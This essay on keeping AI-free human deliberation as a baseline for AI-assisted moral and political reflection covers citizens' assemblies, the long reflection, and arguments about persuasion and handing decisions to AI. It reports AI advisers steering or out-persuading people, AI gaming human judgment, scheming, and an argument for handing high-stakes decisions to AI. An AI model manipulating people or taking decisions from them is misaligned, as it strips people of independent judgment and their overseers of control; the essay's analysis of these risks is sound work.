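# Keeping unassisted human deliberation as a baseline for AI-assisted reflection

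## What it means to keep unassisted deliberation as a baseline

Unassisted deliberation is reasoning by people, alone or in groups, without advice, mediation or drafting from AI. People increasingly use AI systems to think through moral and political questions, and one proposed safeguard is to keep some deliberation unassisted, so that anyone can compare the conclusions people reach with and without AI help. The concern is that an AI system may have more information than the people who consult it and may also be more persuasive, in which case they cannot easily tell by introspection whether it has informed them or only persuaded them.

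Suppose a city picks two panels of 50 residents at random and asks both whether the law should allow doctor-assisted dying for people who are suffering but not terminally ill. Both panels read the same briefing, hear the same doctors, lawyers and disability campaigners, and meet for the same two weekends. Members of one panel can also question a chatbot whenever they like. At the end, 31 members of that panel vote to change the law, compared with 22 members of the other.

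The case is hypothetical, but a real assembly has carried out the AI-assisted half of it. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes the first German assembly whose members could use an AI system designed for the purpose. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal loaded a chatbot with the information that experts had given the assembly, and members could question it at any time. Blank studied the assembly through observation, interviews and surveys before, during and after, but describes no second panel that worked without the chatbot.

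In the invented case, the chatbot may have caused the nine-vote gap by explaining the law more clearly than the lawyers did, or by favoring one side. It may also have had no effect, and the gap may be due to chance. If the chatbot had no effect and every member voted independently, two panels of 50 would still end up nine or more votes apart roughly one time in eleven. Members of a panel also influence one another, which makes chance gaps larger. A divergence between assisted and unassisted groups is a difference larger than chance and ordinary variation between groups would produce, and the nine-vote gap may well be too small to count.

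The chatbot in this case is an AI adviser, a system that a person or group consults about what to believe, value or decide. An AI mediator instead drafts statements for a group or manages its discussion. One example is the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from 2024 that uses participants' opinions and criticisms to write group statements that most of them are likely to endorse.

Either kind of system can steer people, which means moving them toward a conclusion by means they would not endorse if they understood them. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a chatbot that answered every question about suffering with a patient's story, and every question about abuse of the law with a statistic, could steer a panel on assisted dying even if its developers had never considered the subject.

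In an experiment, an arm is one of the conditions to which participants are assigned, and the baseline is the unassisted result used for comparison with the assisted one. Choosing the baseline takes some care. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with three arms. Before a live, anonymous group discussion of a policy, some participants watched a seven-minute video, some followed written instructions for reflecting on the topic, and some reflected in dialogue with an AI. A difference between the AI arm and the video arm could come from the AI or from having reflected at all. Comparing the AI arm with the written-instructions arm comes much closer to isolating what the AI added.

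### How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls work

Unassisted deliberation can still be influenced by human experts, facilitators and written materials, and the two best-known formats rely on them heavily.

A citizens' assembly, as DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines it, is a broadly representative group of people, selected by lottery, who spend significant time learning and deliberating with facilitators and then form collective recommendations. DemocracyNext is a research institute that promotes such bodies. Its staff and co-authors, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar processes worldwide. Details vary, but a typical assembly goes like this:

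1. Organisers send invitations to a large number of randomly chosen households. From the people who accept, a second lottery picks members so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and district.
2. Members receive a briefing, then hear experts and advocates with opposing views and question them.
3. They talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps a few confident speakers from taking over.
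4. They draft recommendations, amend them and vote. The report goes to the authority that commissioned the assembly, which usually remains free to reject it.

A deliberative poll starts from the same kind of random sample, but its result is the change in participants' individual answers to a questionnaire. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the format to find out what the public would think if it had good conditions for thinking. Members of the sample first answer the questionnaire. Those who attend get balanced briefing materials, discuss them in moderated small groups, and agree on questions that a panel of competing experts then answers in front of everyone. At the end they answer the same questionnaire again. They draft no joint statement and need not agree on the issues. Organisers can also survey a separate sample that never deliberates, to see how much opinion changed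 without deliberation.

Deliberative polls are easier to use as a baseline than assemblies because their results can be compared numerically if the questionnaires are identical. Assemblies produce written recommendations, which may be worded differently without disagreeing, so someone has to judge whether they conflict. Ease of comparison is part of the polls' appeal for AI evaluators. *DeliberationBench* (2026) already uses opinion changes from past deliberative polls as a standard for assessing the influence of language models.

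AI can enter either format at almost any stage, sometimes before the members arrive. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes a test of ChatGPT as a source of briefing materials and judges its briefings on assisted dying helpful. A panel that worked from such a briefing would hardly count as unassisted, even if no member used a chatbot.

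### The long reflection

Some philosophers have asked the same question about humanity as a whole. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, secure from catastrophe, works out its values before it takes irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. William MacAskill described it in a 2018 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then build a society that reflects as much as possible and keeps its options open, perhaps for a million years. He argues that because most people in most eras have confidently believed morally terrible things, people today probably do too. In another interview, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Toby Ord's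 2020 book *The Precipice* makes the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase strategy, after what he calls existential security and before the achievement of humanity's potential. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which Ord writes that humanity could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". He suggested centuries or more, according to *Long reflection*. Discussing the book in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, he said that people now need only avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst, without settling what goodness fundamentally is.

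AI advisers could speed up reflection and help people coordinate. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in 1,000, which would make the delay far easier to accept. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that AI could negotiate on people's behalf and help them digest complicated information. It prefers paths that make many people wiser over paths that abruptly take humans out of the loop. As early as 2018, MacAskill thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred to have them do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps even create new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the judgment about right and wrong or handed it over very gradually.

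Under that division of labour, if nearly all the arguments the human judges hear come from machines, keeping the final say protects them only as far as they can notice when the arguments are skewed. MacAskill also hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and said that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists. But people who all consult the same adviser might converge because of its influence. A group that reflected without the adviser would help show whether that had happened.

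### Comparison, check and reserve

People who favour AI-free deliberation can want it for quite different purposes, and a design that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

In the assisted-dying case, the AI-free panel serves as a comparison to show what AI changes, much as a placebo group shows what a drug changes. It needs no authority, but it must resemble the assisted panel in everything except the AI, and it must finish before its members learn what the other panel decided.

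An AI-free body can also serve as a check if it has the authority to stop or delay a decision and a rule about when to do so. It does not need a matching AI-assisted body for comparison. A city council, for example, could refuse to act on any AI-assisted recommendation until an unassisted assembly had approved it, without ever finding out how much the AI had contributed.

Unassisted deliberation can also serve as a reserve that keeps human skill alive in case people need it again, if only to judge the AI's work. Chwalisz and colleagues do not propose a reserve by that name, but they give an argument for one. They compare deliberative ability to a set of muscles, including self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue and the willingness to sit through conflict, and argue that these weaken without exercise. They borrow a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer to separate helpful tools from harmful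 ones. A tool is complementary if the skill persists after the tool is gone, as arithmetic does for someone who trained on an abacus, and competitive if the skill decays. Chwalisz and colleagues do not object to machine transcription or translation, and think participants lose almost nothing by using them. They are much warier of letting an AI make sense of the discussion for the group.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet applied Krakauer's test to many of these technologies, so their sorting rests largely on reasoning rather than measurement. The test requires taking the tool away and observing what people can still do. Even an organiser who welcomes AI therefore has a reason to run some sessions without it.

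An unassisted panel is a worse baseline for comparison if it also has other jobs. If it has a veto, lobbyists have a reason to approach its members, and the members have a reason to vote with the consequences in mind. The panel then differs from the AI-assisted panel in more than its lack of AI. People who have sat through ten assemblies also make a poor baseline, because they no longer resemble a random sample of the public.

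Four practical forms cover most of the ground, and they suit the three jobs unequally.

| Form | Comparison | Check | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel panels, one with AI and one without | Best suited, if a lottery assigns members and conditions match | Only if the authority has promised to respond to a gap | Slight, since the panels disband |
| Standing AI-free assembly | Poor, unless an assisted assembly takes the same questions | Best suited | Good, if membership rotates and many people get practice |
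| Waiting period before a decision | None by itself | Delays a decision but cannot refuse it | Only if people use the time to deliberate without AI |
| First vote before anyone consults AI | Partial: shows movement, but not its cause | Weak: leaves a record that objectors can cite | Some: everyone has to form a view unaided |

The first vote is the cheapest of these, because it needs only one panel, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of another weekend's thought. Organisers who can afford two panels get a better estimate by taking a first vote in both. Suppose that in the assisted-dying case, 24 members of the chatbot panel and 21 members of the unassisted panel favoured a change in the law at the start. The chatbot panel then gained seven votes and the unassisted panel gained one. The estimate of the chatbot's effect would fall from nine votes to six, because the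 panels already differed by three votes before anyone used the chatbot.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has no single founding proposal, and its parts are spread across three literatures. Writers on deliberative democracy know how to run the panels, and some now worry about lost skill, but their pilots with AI mostly test whether the tool helps the assembly. AI evaluators contribute the experimental arms and the measures. They use human deliberation as a measuring instrument and rarely consider whether it should have any say over a decision. Writers on the long-term future describe the largest stakes but give the least detail. MacAskill said in 2018 that he would love to see far more work on how a long reflection would run, and his own sketch leaves judgment with humans but doesn't set up a group that reasons apart from the AI's arguments. In *What sort of post-superintelligence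 society should we aim for?*, he treats the long reflection as only one version of a broader goal he calls "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that is. His provisional list of what such a society would need includes collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, but it doesn't include an AI-free group to test whether they do.

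## The arguments for and against AI-free deliberation

Many of the arguments for and against AI-free deliberation come from disputes over related questions, such as whether humanity should pause AI development or hand its hardest decisions to machines. An argument from one of those disputes may support using an unassisted panel for comparison but not giving it a veto, or the reverse.

### Influence that every assisted group shares

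The argument from detection applies most directly to a baseline:

1. Groups that consult the same AI adviser, or advisers that developers trained in similar ways, may all move in the same direction for the same bad reason.
2. Comparing assisted groups with one another reveals only the ways in which they differ.
3. So if every group has AI help, no comparison between groups will reveal an influence that they all share.

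Suppose twenty cities each ask a panel of 50 people whether to change the law on assisted dying, and all twenty panels use the same chatbot. The votes for change range from 25 to 37 and average 31. Even if panels without the chatbot would have averaged 25, these results would look like a stable public judgment with ordinary variation. Another hundred assisted panels would make the estimate of the assisted average more precise, but would still not show what the average would have been without the chatbot.

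The best reply to this argument is that researchers can look for shared influence in other ways. They could read the transcripts, compare chatbots from developers with different aims, or give some panels a chatbot instructed to favour one side and see how far the vote moves. A city that did all this would catch a good deal of the influence without an unassisted group. But someone has to judge whether a transcript is fair, and that person may find the chatbot's arguments as convincing as the panel did. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has warned that people can measure progress on philosophical questions only by human judgment, and that it may be easier for AI systems to game that judgment than to make real progress. Members of an unassisted panel have at least not heard the chatbot's arguments. Comparing their vote with the assisted panel's can expose a gap,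 though it cannot show which panel reached the better conclusion.

### Persuasive advisers

Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds on the merits. The argument from persuasion has two premises: AI advisers can change people's opinions more than human experts can, and some of that extra persuasiveness works as well for bad conclusions as for good ones. If both are true, a change of mind after talking to an AI is weaker evidence that the new opinion is right, so people have a reason to want some conclusions formed without AI.

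Greater persuasive power can make agreement weaker evidence that the persuader is right. Suppose a human advocate wins over 60% of listeners when she is right and 30% when she is wrong. Listeners are then twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. An AI that won over 90% when right and 80% when wrong would persuade many more people, but they would be only about 1.1 times as likely to agree with it when it was right.

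*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, supports the first premise. The AI systems it tested out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results alone don't settle the second premise, because a donation measures how much someone was persuaded, not why, and the AI may have persuaded donors by giving them better information about the charity.

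One argument against AI-free deliberation is that people also persuade one another by bad means without AI. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) lists being easy to manipulate among humanity's main flaws, and several of its examples long predate chatbots, including hero worship, infatuation, and plausible philosophical systems such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism and dialectical materialism. A charismatic barrister can mislead an unassisted panel. Organisers could also try to cancel the AI's advantage by giving each side an equally skilled AI advocate, much as a deliberative poll gives each side an expert. This would work best on questions with two clear sides, and less well if the same developer trained both advocates, since both might leave out the same considerations.

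### Fewer independent sources

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* credits much of society's moral progress to ideas spreading slowly among many people with different blind spots who can point out each other's errors. The commenter warns that if AIs take over large parts of society's thinking, "a few hugely-prolific, mode-collapsed nodes" will dominate this exchange. Mode collapse is a model's tendency to produce a narrow range of outputs even when many others would do. If progress depends on varied critics, and reliance on AI makes them more alike, then society should keep much of its reasoning free of AI influence.

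The commenter adds that the outcome of reflection depends on the path it takes. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy will interpret Eastern ideas in Western terms, and slightly different versions of the same process may end in fierce disagreement. Many separate groups would at least explore many paths.

Even modest similarity between groups' errors can remove most of the benefit of having many groups. If the errors of 100 groups are independent, averaging their conclusions removes nearly all the error. But if the errors of every pair of groups have a correlation of 0.2, the average is about as accurate as the average of five independent groups.

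Human groups make correlated errors too, however. Members of an assembly hear the same experts, and they probably went to similar schools and follow the same news. An AI adviser could introduce them to a view that nobody in the room had considered. The argument therefore depends on whether assisted groups' errors correlate more than unassisted groups' errors do, which has to be measured. Even if they do, that supports having many small unassisted groups and gives little support to a single national AI-free assembly.

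### Who counts as a partner in deliberation

Theorists of deliberative democracy commonly hold that a collective decision binds people who dislike it partly because they, or people like them, could argue about it with others as equals. Pressly argues in a 2026 draft that AI agents fail deliberative theory's criteria for partners in deliberation. If a decision also loses authority when something other than those partners has shaped it, then people who must live under a decision can reasonably want one that humans reached among themselves, even if the AI was accurate and entirely honest.

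The added premise is hard to defend in that form. Doctors, facilitators and briefing writers all shape an assembly's decision without being partners in it, and few people think an assembly loses its authority by listening to a doctor. A chatbot that repeats what the experts told the assembly, like the one Blank studied in Germany, resembles a reference book more than a fellow member. The argument is stronger against an AI mediator that writes the statement members vote on. If members later ask why a sentence is there, a human drafter can answer for it, but it's unclear what it would mean for an AI mediator to do so.

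### The flaws that an unassisted group keeps

Unassisted people may be bad at working out what to value. Dai thinks they have no workable moral framework, because theories that judge acts by their results, by duties or by the agent's character all have serious problems. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't notice how bad they are. In practice, he writes, morality is a kind of status game, and in most places careful thought earns little status. People also don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix these faults. Removing AI from a panel doesn't fix them either, so if he is right, an unassisted group's conclusions deserve little trust, and agreement among many such groups may only reflect shared flaws.

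The errors of an unassisted group matter less than they seem to if the group serves only as a comparison. Doctors can learn what a drug does by comparing treated patients with a placebo group, even though the people in the placebo group are sick. The errors matter much more if the unassisted group has a veto, because its mistakes then affect everyone.

Dai chose his list to cover flaws that look hard to fix even with AI assistance. He concludes that people cannot yet safely "serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs", but not that they should rely on AI. He instead proposes a long process of repair, the Long Self-Correction, which he admits may fail. He hopes it can succeed because people seem, mysteriously, to have made progress on these problems over a very long time. He therefore wants to preserve the conditions under which they made that progress and to give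 nobody the power to derail the process permanently.

Dai cites the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a case of people overrating their own philosophical competence, but one commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* replies that it looks more like fraud and bad incentives. Another thinks improving circumstances explain moral progress. Mass media made decent behaviour more rewarding by putting public figures under scrutiny, and machines made it easier by doing work for which people once used slaves. On that account, leaving people alone to think would not produce further progress unless their circumstances also kept improving.

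Toby Ord also replied to Dai there. He agreed with so much that he endorsed both proposals instead of seeing them as alternatives, and he treated Dai's list as an account of what people would have to fix during a long reflection. He was less pessimistic, though, and said he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. He argued that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality dramatically over thousands of years, often when only a tiny number of scattered people were free to think about it. He expects the process to succeed if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time.

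They still disagree about the order of events. Ord keeps the order in *The Precipice*, which puts security first. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only once the correction is largely finished, because flawed people might lock in a bad direction early on, or stop too soon because they feel sure they have the answer. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also thinks that giving the process a formal structure could make traps more likely, which is a difficulty for proposals to turn the long reflection into an official AI-free institution.

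Dai asked whether Ord had meant the long reflection to come before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Ord said he had pictured it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. He said that in an ideally managed world, people would meanwhile develop narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica. Ord's version would therefore exclude superintelligent advisers but allow a lot of software, and it leaves open how much help a person can have and still count as unassisted.

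### Handing the decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further than recommending AI advice. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs could greatly exceed people in virtue, intelligence and speed.
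2. Most of the value that the future could contain depends on correct answers to a few very hard moral questions. People probably won't find those answers, and probably wouldn't act on them if an AI supplied them.
3. AIs that reflect on moral arguments and revise their values accordingly have a better chance of doing both.
4. So, once such AIs have proved themselves, they should make most high-stakes decisions.

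The main example for the second premise comes from population ethics, the study of how to value creating new lives. Totalists judge a population by the sum of its members' welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the largest total comes from enormous numbers of barely happy lives, a totalist's ideal world could be bad overall according to critical-level theorists. Their ideal world, in turn, might have about 1% of the value a totalist thinks possible.

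Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the correct one. If people keep control, Bentham's Bulldog expects that nobody will steer the world by any moral theory, and guesses that such a world would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The argument relies heavily on these two guesses, which together put the value of human control below 1% of the best outcome. Handing control to AI would then look like the better bet even with a 5% chance of the best outcome and a 95% chance of a worthless one. The comparison changes if a failed handoff could be much worse than worthless, or if human control would turn out better than guessed.

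If the argument succeeds, giving an AI-free assembly a veto would be a mistake, because the assembly would sometimes block decisions better than its own. The essay also responds to the argument from legitimacy, suggesting that the future may contain vast numbers of digital minds with interests of their own, and that human control could disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. One way to hand off control would be to give AIs political rights. A compromise would let people keep control of the resources near them.

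Bentham's Bulldog does not think current AIs are ready for a handoff, since their preferences are not stable enough. Before any handoff, there should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are willing to revise their values, and have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. They should also be good at philosophy, and one proposed test is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at it than the best humans. By then, though, most philosophers may have spent years thinking with the AIs they are rating, which could partly explain a favourable verdict. So even someone who accepts the case for a handoff has a reason to keep some competent people whose judgment AI has not shaped, at least until the handoff.

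The case for a handoff also doesn't require anyone to skip reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, by the same blogger, supports something close to a long reflection to keep private actors from transforming the cosmos by accident.

### Whether human conclusions have special standing

A more modest argument against the baseline assumes only that AIs can match human philosophers. A participant in a forum exchange described it to MacAskill as one of three positions he might hold. If developers can train AIs to be at least as good as the best human philosophers on the questions that philosophers now discuss, the argument goes, then the AIs are no more likely than people to go wrong on unfamiliar questions, and there is no special reason to think the conclusions human philosophers would have reached are correct. So when AIs reach different conclusions, the difference alone is not a sign of a problem.

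If moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, this argument is persuasive, although it assumes that what holds for familiar questions also holds for unfamiliar ones, which is hard to test. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, gives a reason to doubt it for another kind of question. He separates learning, which is forming more accurate beliefs, from what he calls becoming, which is changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning enormously, but becoming takes experience and practice, and he thinks it happens on the timescale of a human life.

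Torges argues that no report from an AI can settle what a person values. An AI might simulate someone many times and report that, with more reflection, she would come to value a particular crystalline structure above all else. She doesn't value it now, and hearing the forecast won't change that. A different way of simulating her reflection might have produced another answer, and no procedure is uniquely correct. She could hand her decisions to an AI, but she would still have to choose whether it should serve her present values or the ones she might acquire. Torges also thinks that even if moral facts exist, people may not feel moved to act on them just because a machine has reported them.

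On this view, a conclusion that people reach about their own values has special standing, because reaching it is part of what makes the values theirs. In the assisted-dying case, the chatbot may well be the better source on how often patients change their minds, but the panel has to decide for itself how to weigh a patient's freedom against the protection of vulnerable people.

Torges does not ask for AI-free deliberation, however. He thinks AI can act as a mentor, coach or friend, and that people will have to learn to tell whether its influence is helping or undermining them. A similar idea appears in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*. One commenter argues that people construct their values as they meet new situations, rather than discovering values that were already complete. Another accepts that values may develop in several legitimate ways, but insists that some ways, such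 as joining a cult, are illegitimate. If both are right, an assisted and an unassisted group could end up with different values without either having made a mistake, and how each group formed its values would matter more than how far those values differed.

### The costs of waiting

Deliberation without AI may be slower. Torges observes that estimates of the long reflection's length have fallen from thousands of years to, in his impression, perhaps weeks or months, because people now assume that AI would do much of the thinking. Insisting on reflection without AI does harm if it takes far longer and people suffer or die from problems that a faster process would have solved. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that some decisions during rapid technological change will need to be made faster than any human can make them.

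Ord thinks the delay is acceptable for humanity as a whole. He told Dai that he would ideally allow thousands of years, and had calculated an upper limit of millions of years before humanity would lose an appreciable fraction of its future. That loss is small if one cares about everyone who might ever live, but the delay would seriously harm someone with an illness that better technology could cure this decade. Ord's calculation doesn't settle how to weigh the two.

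Keeping options open for so long could also have political drawbacks. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the economist's objection that many small, correlated choices often add up to practically irreversible change within a few decades. Preventing that for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord considers part of Hanson's criticism a straw man, since he and MacAskill proposed delaying only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and not banning every new technology until the reflection was over. This narrower proposal is much less intrusive, but it would not prevent the gradual change Hanson describes. *Long reflection* records a related criticism, that eliminating nearly all existential risk beforehand would itself require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as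 global governance and cognitive enhancement, which people were supposed to reflect on first.

How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on what the extra time would achieve. *Wei Dai's Shortform* argues that without a pause of perhaps several decades, humanity probably can't reduce all the risks from AI to an acceptable level, even leaving aside AI takeover. Protecting the welfare of AI systems, for example, may depend on understanding consciousness. One reply is that extra time has steeply diminishing returns. If its value grows with the logarithm of the time available, extending six months to a year is worth as much as extending ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

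Dai answered that success may require solving several problems at once, and illustrated this with a formula. Suppose the chance of solving one problem in time is 50% with no delay, and the chance of failure halves with every decade of delay. The chance of success rises to 75% after one decade and 87.5% after two, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them rises from about 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Returns still diminish eventually, but a short delay captures much less of the benefit than it would if returns were logarithmic.

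These drawbacks arise only when a decision has to wait for unassisted people to finish. Two panels can meet on the same weekends, one with a chatbot and one without. A council in a hurry can act on the assisted panel's advice and compare the two panels' conclusions afterwards. It would have to pay for a second panel but would lose no time, though it might discover too late that the chatbot had changed the outcome of the vote.

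## Whether purely unassisted judgment is a coherent standard

The AI-free panel in the assisted-dying case gets plenty of help. Someone wrote its briefing and chose its doctors, a facilitator decides who speaks next, and the members bring a language, an education and opinions they have absorbed from other people all their lives. A critic can reasonably ask why a chatbot should count as assistance when none of this does. The critic may add that if every judgment is assisted, nobody can meet a standard of unassisted judgment.

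### Thinking with notebooks and other people

This critic's strongest philosophical support comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that things outside the skull can be part of a person's thinking. One example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when it happens outside.

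Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and they argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. Three conditions make this plausible: Otto nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, and he accepts it automatically. They also mention a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted the information earlier, but consider it debatable. They think another person could serve the same purpose as the notebook if there were enough trust, reliance and access.

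"The Extended Mind" (1998) said the internet was likely to fail its conditions for being part of a person's mind, at least for most people. But someone who now takes every hard question to the same chatbot, and accepts what it tells her, may well meet the first three. Taking the chatbot away from her would then be like taking away part of her mind. A panel of such people without AI would show how they judge with that part missing, and the critic could say that the panel with the chatbot is more natural.

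Clark and Chalmers discuss an opposing view they call the Naked Mind, which holds that only the resources people can use anywhere are really theirs. They reply that a tool needs only to be reliably available, and that brains also fail at times, such as when people are asleep or drunk. But they grant that the portable core is interesting in its own right. An organiser who wants to know what people conclude without a chatbot can therefore accept that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. She is asking what a person does when one part of the system is missing, much as neurologists learn about brain regions from patients who have lost them.

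But what the organiser learns will depend on her members' history with chatbots. A navigator who loses a satellite receiver after relying on it for twenty years may do worse than one who trained with paper charts. Similarly, taking a chatbot from someone who has long relied on it shows how well they manage without it now, but not how they would have reasoned if they had never had it.

If minds can extend into tools, people also have a reason to want a comparison with unassisted thinking. Otto can safely accept what his notebook says because he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he believes an entry that someone else has slipped into the notebook, and they suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If a chatbot can be part of someone's mind, its developer can alter that mind with a software update.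 As people's thinking merges more closely with an adviser, it becomes more useful to have other people who can show them what they might have thought without it.

### What sets an AI adviser apart

An AI adviser can respond to each user individually, be more capable than the user, reach millions of people at once, and have values its maker chose. Each of these features has a human precedent. A facilitator responds to individuals, a doctor knows more than her patients, and a newspaper reaches millions of readers with a political line its owner chose.

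An influence that both adapts to each person and reaches every panel at once is much less familiar than one that does only one of these. A newspaper prints the same editorial for everybody, so its rivals can read and answer it. A chatbot may have a different conversation with each member of a panel, which leaves a critic with no single text to answer. A persuasive doctor can also tailor her replies, but she can't do it in every panel in the country on the same weekend, so her biases are less likely than a chatbot's to influence all the panels. If the chatbot is also more capable than the members, they will have trouble finding its biases themselves.

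The differences are matters of degree. A spelling checker has hardly any of these features, while a human consultant who advised every assembly in the country would have several. The differences are reasons to test the effect of AI advisers before that of, say, printed briefings, but they don't prove that the chatbot's advice is bad. "Unassisted" is then a relative term, like "unaccompanied" in music. An unaccompanied choir may have a conductor, a score and years of lessons, as long as no instruments play.

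### Natural states and historical snapshots

People who talk about a baseline may have quite different things in mind:

- a natural state, meaning what people would think if nothing had influenced them;
- a historical snapshot, meaning what people thought at some date;
- a fair procedure, meaning a way of deliberating whose results people have good reason to accept;
- an experimental contrast, meaning a group that differs from the assisted group only in lacking the AI.

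The critic's objection rules out the natural state as a standard. Someone who grew up without language or teachers would have no opinion about assisted dying, let alone a purer one. Murphy (1999) compares two similar objections to philosophical theories that remove too much from the people they describe. Critics of John Rawls said that the people in his thought experiment about justice were too detached from any particular life to make decisions. David Sobel said that theories about perfectly informed people remove limits that help shape people's capacity to value things.

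A historical snapshot is easier to defend. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that humanity could commit in advance to using its 2026 values as an anchor. The commenter also advised against pursuing any one set of values too hard, because even slow and varied reflection could produce values that would be terrible if people took them to the limit. Society could instead start with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. If almost everyone later adopted values that the people of 2026 would actively hate, the commenter thought the most likely explanation would be that some all-consuming ideology had taken over.

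The same commenter objected that past civilisations that had done this would probably have locked in values such as worshipping God and wives obeying their husbands, and concluded that "this idea clearly needs some work".

The objection is very strong if the snapshot binds later generations, but weaker if it only gives them a reason to look into what has changed. Many people in 1826 would have hated the idea of women voting, so a binding snapshot of their values would have prevented it. A snapshot used only as an alarm would have raised a false alarm when women gained the vote, which would have led only to an inquiry.

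The critic's objection also doesn't rule out using the snapshot as a record, since a survey can be useful even though many things influenced its respondents. But the snapshot is a poor way to find out what AI changed. Suppose 55% of people favour a new law on assisted dying in 2026 and 80% favour it in 2046. Chatbots might explain the rise, but so might an older population or twenty years of experience with similar laws abroad. The snapshot also isn't free of AI influence, since many people already use chatbots in 2026.

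A baseline of unassisted judgment also covers only the questions people had thought about when it was made. The 2026 proposal compares predicting one's values in very unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. A high-school student may be sure she values being a doctor because her parents would be proud, then find out after more than ten years of training that she hates the work. People's answers in 2026 about the rights of digital minds, for example, could be equally poor guides to what they would think after living with such minds.

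### Whether reflection has one correct endpoint

A fair procedure can include language, experts and facilitators, so the critic's objection does not apply to this kind of baseline. Rawls's considered judgments, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), are a good example. They are judgments that people make in conditions favourable to judging well, which excludes those they make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. People then revise these judgments and their general principles until the two fit together, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. He does not require the judgments to come from an untaught mind, and he leaves open whether different people would reach the same principles.

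Full-information accounts define a person's good as, roughly, what she would want for her own life if she knew all the relevant facts and could vividly imagine every life open to her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the attraction with simple cases in which the better-informed desire seems better. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

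If such an account is right, defenders of AI advisers have a good argument. A chatbot that tells people relevant facts moves them closer to what they would want with full information. The unassisted panel knows less, so its vote is no more of a standard than the thirsty man's first wish. The argument's strength depends on whether full information would settle what people ought to value.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that it would not. She discusses the "Ideal Advisor", an imagined version of a person who knows everything relevant and advises the real one. Her first argument, as Norlin (1995) summarises it in a review, is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Suppose someone bluntly tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. If the person herself lacks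 empathy, she may have no reason to care what her empathetic advisor wants.

Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which capacities to develop. To fully appreciate either life, a normal person must already be a certain kind of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that no independent personality would be left to prefer either.

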